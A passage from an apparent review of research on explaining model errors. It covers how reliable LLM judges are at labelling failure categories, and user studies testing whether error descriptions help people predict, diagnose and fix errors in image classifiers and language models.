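Beesetty then gave Claude the native speakers' instructions. On the 106 answers that everyone gave a definite label, its kappa with the second group of native speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The model was the same, so the original instructions must have caused most of the disagreement. Those instructions defined the category more broadly, included no example, and required Claude to search for evidence of every category and to judge against the reference answer. Beesetty didn't test these differences separately. The two groups of people had also seen the same example,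 which may have led them to the same narrow reading.

A second LLM judge would have been a poor substitute for the native speakers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's kappa on the category was 0.348 with Claude but at most 0.090 with either group of people.

#### The order of the categories

Collapse's share of all failures also depended on the fixed order in which the program tested the categories, because it kept only the first match. Claude found evidence for more than one category in 50.1 per cent of the failures, nearly always for Collapse and "Reasoning Drift", in which a later step introduces an error that carries through. Across the six possible orders, Collapse accounted for between 26.4 and 76.4 per cent of failures. Testing Drift before Collapse changed the most common category for 11 of the 12 models.

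Some of the apparent failures came from faults in the problems. In one pair of problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations omitted that certain puppies had spots. The reference answer was 89 per cent, but the translated text supported an answer of 11 per cent. Claude assigned the category Collapse to 27 of the 32 sampled answers to these problems, while the two groups of native speakers assigned it to four and eight. Over the whole sample, Claude used the category 1.81 times as often as the first group. Without the set of problems that included this pair, the ratio was 1.17.

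This single-author preprint is based on only eight problem structures and one main category. Each group had one reviewer per language, and Claude Sonnet 5 was also one of the 12 models under test. The figures may not be typical of LLM judges.

#### A second set of fixed categories

A similar gap between people and LLM judges appears in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, a study of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026) sorted 30,000 answers into six categories. Two people who labelled 300 of the answers had a kappa of 0.906. Two passes by LLM judges over another 600 agreed on 71.3 per cent. Agreement was 90.3 per cent for answers without a failure, 80.6 per cent for "Shortcut Collapse", in which the model skips necessary steps, and zero for the 36 cases of "Confidence Snowballing", in which one early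 error carries through otherwise correct reasoning.

One of the paper's main findings is that quantization nearly eliminated Confidence Snowballing in a small Llama model, where it had accounted for 15.8 per cent of wrong answers. Oladri and colleagues say they have less confidence in results for this category. Because there was no agreement between the two passes, the change could be due to how the judge assigned labels rather than how the model reasoned.

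#### What carries over to free descriptions

Both studies used categories that the researchers had fixed beforehand, whereas many error-explanation methods produce free-form descriptions. These descriptions don't depend on the order of a list, but when an answer has several faults, there is still a choice of which one to report. ErrorMap reports the first major error, and the method of Chirkova and colleagues reports the most important one. For the model that miscalculated the price of the pens and then gave the discount instead of the price, these instructions could produce different descriptions. A judge with only one reference description might then mark a correct description as wrong.

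Judges of free descriptions also have to make interpretive decisions. The judge in *NEMO*, for example, scores whether an explanation identifies what was responsible for an error. Beesetty's results don't show how reliable such judges are, but they do show that high agreement on right and wrong answers is no evidence that a judge is reliable on interpretive decisions. To test a judge, a developer can give it and two people the same written instructions and sample of cases. If the people agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge is the problem. If the people also disagree with each other, the instructions or the descriptions are probably too vague.

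## Whether explanations help people predict and fix errors

A correct error description can still be useless to its reader. If a street-scene model does badly at night, a driver who knows this can watch the road more closely after dark, but a developer may need to know that motion blur, not darkness, causes the errors. Even the right diagnosis won't improve the model if the developer can't get better training images. Whether users can foresee errors, whether developers form correct hypotheses and whether the model improves are therefore separate questions. A preference ranking, such as the one in which AI practitioners put SciTX's explanations first, doesn't measure any of these outcomes.

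### Teaching users when to rely on a model

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues taught people when to trust a model and then measured how well they performed with its help. In one task, people judged whether a blurred street photograph contained a traffic light. They could see an object detector's prediction, its confidence score and a box around any light it had detected.

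The IntegrAI method used the decisions of 25 earlier participants to search for groups of photographs where people relied on the detector too much or too little, and a language model described each group. For each of the ten groups covered in the lessons, participants judged an example and learned whether they and the detector had been right. They then saw the group's description, how accurate people and the detector were on that group, and advice to use or ignore the detector.

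In the other task, GPT-3.5-turbo answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and gave a one-sentence explanation for each answer. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers. "Reminders" means the advice and description appeared during the test whenever a case belonged to a known group.

| Condition | Traffic lights | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
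| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Lessons and reminders | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Reminders only | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Lessons on Domino's groups, without descriptions | 80.4 | – |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, and the gain remained significant after correction for multiple tests. All participants, including those who had no lessons, had read a card briefly summarising the detector's weak spots. The card gave, for example, the detector's accuracy as 62 per cent on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 90 per cent on those with more than five. The lessons therefore improved accuracy beyond what the card alone achieved.

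On MMLU, the lessons made no measurable difference. Judging from the standard errors, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4, so a modest benefit is still possible. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations often already contained warnings, such as a statement that the question didn't give enough information. They also cite the 20-point gap between the model's accuracy and that of people working alone.

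It is unclear whether the descriptions caused the gain on traffic lights. The participants who learned from Domino's groups of photographs had lessons without descriptions, but because they also studied different groups, the comparison can't separate the effect of the descriptions from the effect of the grouping. They scored only 2.2 points lower than participants who had the full lessons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had taken the lessons scored lower when they were shown the descriptions again during the test than when they weren't.

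An earlier study by Mozannar and two co-authors offers some indirect evidence that correct descriptions matter. Participants had to describe the groups themselves, and only half did so accurately. That half performed significantly better on the task. However, people who are good at spotting such patterns may also be better at the task.

### Scoring people on whether they foresee errors

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the accuracy of final answers was the wrong measure for MMLU. They reused the questions and descriptions from the earlier study, but asked people only whether they would use the model for each question, with "uncertain" as a third option. Twenty participants made this choice for 20 questions, took lessons on the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then chose again for the same questions in a different order.

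Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. A gain this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0009). Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for the others.

The two measures can give conflicting results because a person may know that the model is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. Suppose a model answers 74 of 100 questions correctly, but only 10 of the 20 questions about law. A user who always accepts its answers also gets 74 right. After a lesson, the user answers the law questions alone. If the user gets eight of them right, the joint score falls to 72, although the user now has a better idea of when the model fails. A user who knows enough law to get 14 right would raise the score to 78.

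This could explain the difference between Mozannar and colleagues' two tasks. People were as good as the detector at finding traffic lights, so ignoring it did little harm on average, but on MMLU they were far worse than GPT-3.5-turbo. Outside a test, however, users who distrust an answer can look it up or ask someone, so predicting an error is useful even if they couldn't have answered the question themselves.

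The improvement in people's ability to predict errors is less certain than it appears from the statistics. Stringham and colleagues do not describe a group that answered twice without lessons, so practice may account for some of the improvement. After online workers in a pilot misunderstood instructions and gave nonsensical explanations, the researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends. These participants may have been unusually motivated to apply what they had learned.

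The scoring also favours people who remember the lessons. According to a caption in the paper, an answer counted as correct if it was the right choice "based on the onboarding", meaning the lessons. The score may therefore measure how well people applied the descriptions rather than how well they predicted GPT-3.5-turbo's actual errors. This matters most for questions that matched none of the descriptions, where participants were supposed to recognise that no lesson applied. They could hardly have done that before the lessons, so part of the improvement came from how the test was scored.

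The results by subject show both what the descriptions taught people and where they misled them:

| Questions | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Matching no description | 0% | 63% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions explicitly mention nearly all the subjects on which people improved, but none of those on which they got worse. One lesson was that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and participants seem to have applied this to moral scenarios. Before the lessons, they predicted the model would fail on 16 of those questions, and afterwards on only three. They also seem to have applied a warning about mathematics and quantitative calculations to statistics and machine learning, where they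 should have trusted the model.

The wording clearly mattered in these cases, because a description that is accurate for the group it came from can still cause mistakes if readers can't tell what falls outside that group. Some descriptions may also have been poor from the start, since IntegrAI never achieved more than a moderate match with known failure patterns in the recall test.

### Developers' hypotheses about groups of errors

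Developers usually need a hypothesis before they can decide what to fix. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slice discovery algorithms, which automatically group inputs that a model gets wrong, help developers form a correct hypothesis. The model was an image classifier that detected objects such as giraffes, skis and broccoli in everyday photographs.

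Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 groups of up to 20 photographs. Each group came from one of two similar algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's errors. Participants didn't know which source a group came from. For each group, they wrote down a condition under which they thought the model did badly and marked the photographs that fitted it. Three people described each of the 60 groups, which gave 180 hypotheses.

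Johnson and colleagues then used CLIP to search for photographs that matched each hypothesis, checked the matches by hand, and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the hypotheses.

| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
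|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about one in four hypotheses was wrong, and a developer who acted on a wrong one might collect data for a condition the model already handles well.

Participants couldn't tell from the photographs which hypotheses were correct. The number of photographs that fitted a hypothesis was almost uncorrelated with whether it was correct. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 photographs, 60 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms' groups.

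For example, suppose a model misses 20 per cent of all giraffes and also 20 per cent of the 200 giraffes that stand behind trees. An algorithm that looks for similar errors might group 20 of the 40 missed giraffes behind trees. The description "giraffes behind trees" then fits every photograph in the group, even though the trees do not affect the model's accuracy. The developer can discover this only by checking giraffes behind trees that are not in the group.

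People also interpreted the same photographs differently. All three participants gave equivalent hypotheses for only 25 per cent of the algorithms' groups, and they gave three different ones for 30 per cent. An automatic description would give every developer the same starting point, but the study doesn't show whether it would be a better one, because participants saw no automatic descriptions. Domino's advantage therefore comes from its choice of photographs, and the study didn't test the phrases it generates.

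### Letting people revise the descriptions

A tool can make it easier for developers to check descriptions against further examples. Yuan, Miao and colleagues (2025, *VibE*) interviewed seven machine-learning engineers at a technology company before designing one. The engineers seldom tested their hypotheses about errors and often changed the model or the data straight away, because finding matching examples took too long. One had spent an hour or two picking out images by hand.

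VibE groups images by their CLIP vectors, and GPT-4 summarises each group and suggests what distinguishes the worst cases from the best. Engineers can then search the whole dataset for images that match a suspected condition and compare the model's performance on those images with its performance on the rest. Yuan and colleagues watched six engineers use VibE for 15 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud. Each engineer had two to five years' experience with the kind of model they were analysing.

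Five of the six participants formed hypotheses from the generated summaries. One engineer studied a model that detects objects in photographs, starting with a group of images in which it often drew boxes in the wrong places. She followed up a suggestion from GPT-4 and searched for "fruit in market", which matched 77 of the group's 109 images. The suggestion led her to these images, but she found the fault by comparing the boxes herself. The boxes labeled as correct were inconsistent, sometimes surrounding one banana and sometimes the whole pile, so more photographs of fruit wouldn't have solved the problem.

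Another engineer examined a model that draws household objects from new angles, and narrowed the description "objects with holes or cutouts" to "plant container with hole". The model did not do significantly worse than average on the images in the group that didn't match the narrower description. This is weak evidence that the holes were responsible, because the matches included the group's worst cases, and removing those would improve the group's average whatever they had in common.

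*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) lets users rewrite an explanation, remove images from a group or create a new group with a written query. Six experts on driver-assistance systems tried it on detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs.

One expert suspected that snow affected the car detector and created a group of five false alarms and eight missed cars. VISLIX reported that the detector had found only 27 per cent of the cars in this group, which implies three correct detections. The query retrieves only errors, and the system then adds correct detections that look very similar to them. Snowy images that the detector handled well could easily be missing, so the figure doesn't establish that snow is a failure mode.

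The experts liked the system overall, but two found that its explanations could be superficial. Yan and colleagues also found incorrect explanations. According to one, the dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when it had more likely found only part of the dog. Most explanations of the individual errors had mentioned this partial detection, so the mistake probably arose when a language model combined them.

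Interviews like these can show how engineers use a description and what kinds of mistake they notice, but not how often the resulting hypotheses are correct. Neither study had a comparison group, so we also can't tell whether the same engineers would have done worse without the generated text. Yuan and colleagues call for a larger quantitative study.

### Repairing a model with a description

A developer can also use a description to choose or generate training data. The model may then improve because it has more data, even if the description is wrong. A fair test has to compare data obtained using the description with the same amount of data obtained another way.

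Yan and colleagues made such a comparison with the person detector. The experts had saved eight groups of errors, including people on boats, people in vehicles and infants. The researchers trained the detector for one more round on images they selected either for their similarity to the images in each group or for how well they matched the group's description. The table gives mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors.

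| Additional training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.754 |
| Original training data | 0.727 |
| Images selected by resemblance | 0.788 |
| Images selected by description | 0.785 |

Both selections clearly beat another round of training on the original data, so choosing relevant images helped. The descriptions did no better overall than the images themselves, but they produced the largest improvements within several groups, perhaps because they retrieved more varied images. The detector's score also appears to come from the same validation images that supplied the errors, so the gain on new photographs could be smaller.

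DISCERN tests the effect of wording more directly, because Menon and Srivastava generated training examples from both first drafts and refined descriptions. The refined descriptions usually raised the classifier's accuracy slightly more, and the extra data alone can't explain that difference.

Menon and Srivastava also tested how well people understood the classifier's errors. People who read descriptions did over 25 per cent better, in relative terms, than people who saw examples from the groups. This supports using descriptions over raw examples, but it doesn't show that refining the wording helped readers.

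For language models, a developer can often change the prompt instead of the training data. Chirkova and colleagues, whose qualitative judge writes reports on a system's common faults, report that using these reports substantially improved results in a case study on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. But a developer who rewrites a prompt several times and keeps the best version may improve the score anyway, so a higher score alone wouldn't show that the wording of a report mattered. A study could isolate the report's contribution by having one group of developers revise the prompt with the report and another with only the failed answers. Both groups would need the same number of attempts and a final test on questions neither had seen.
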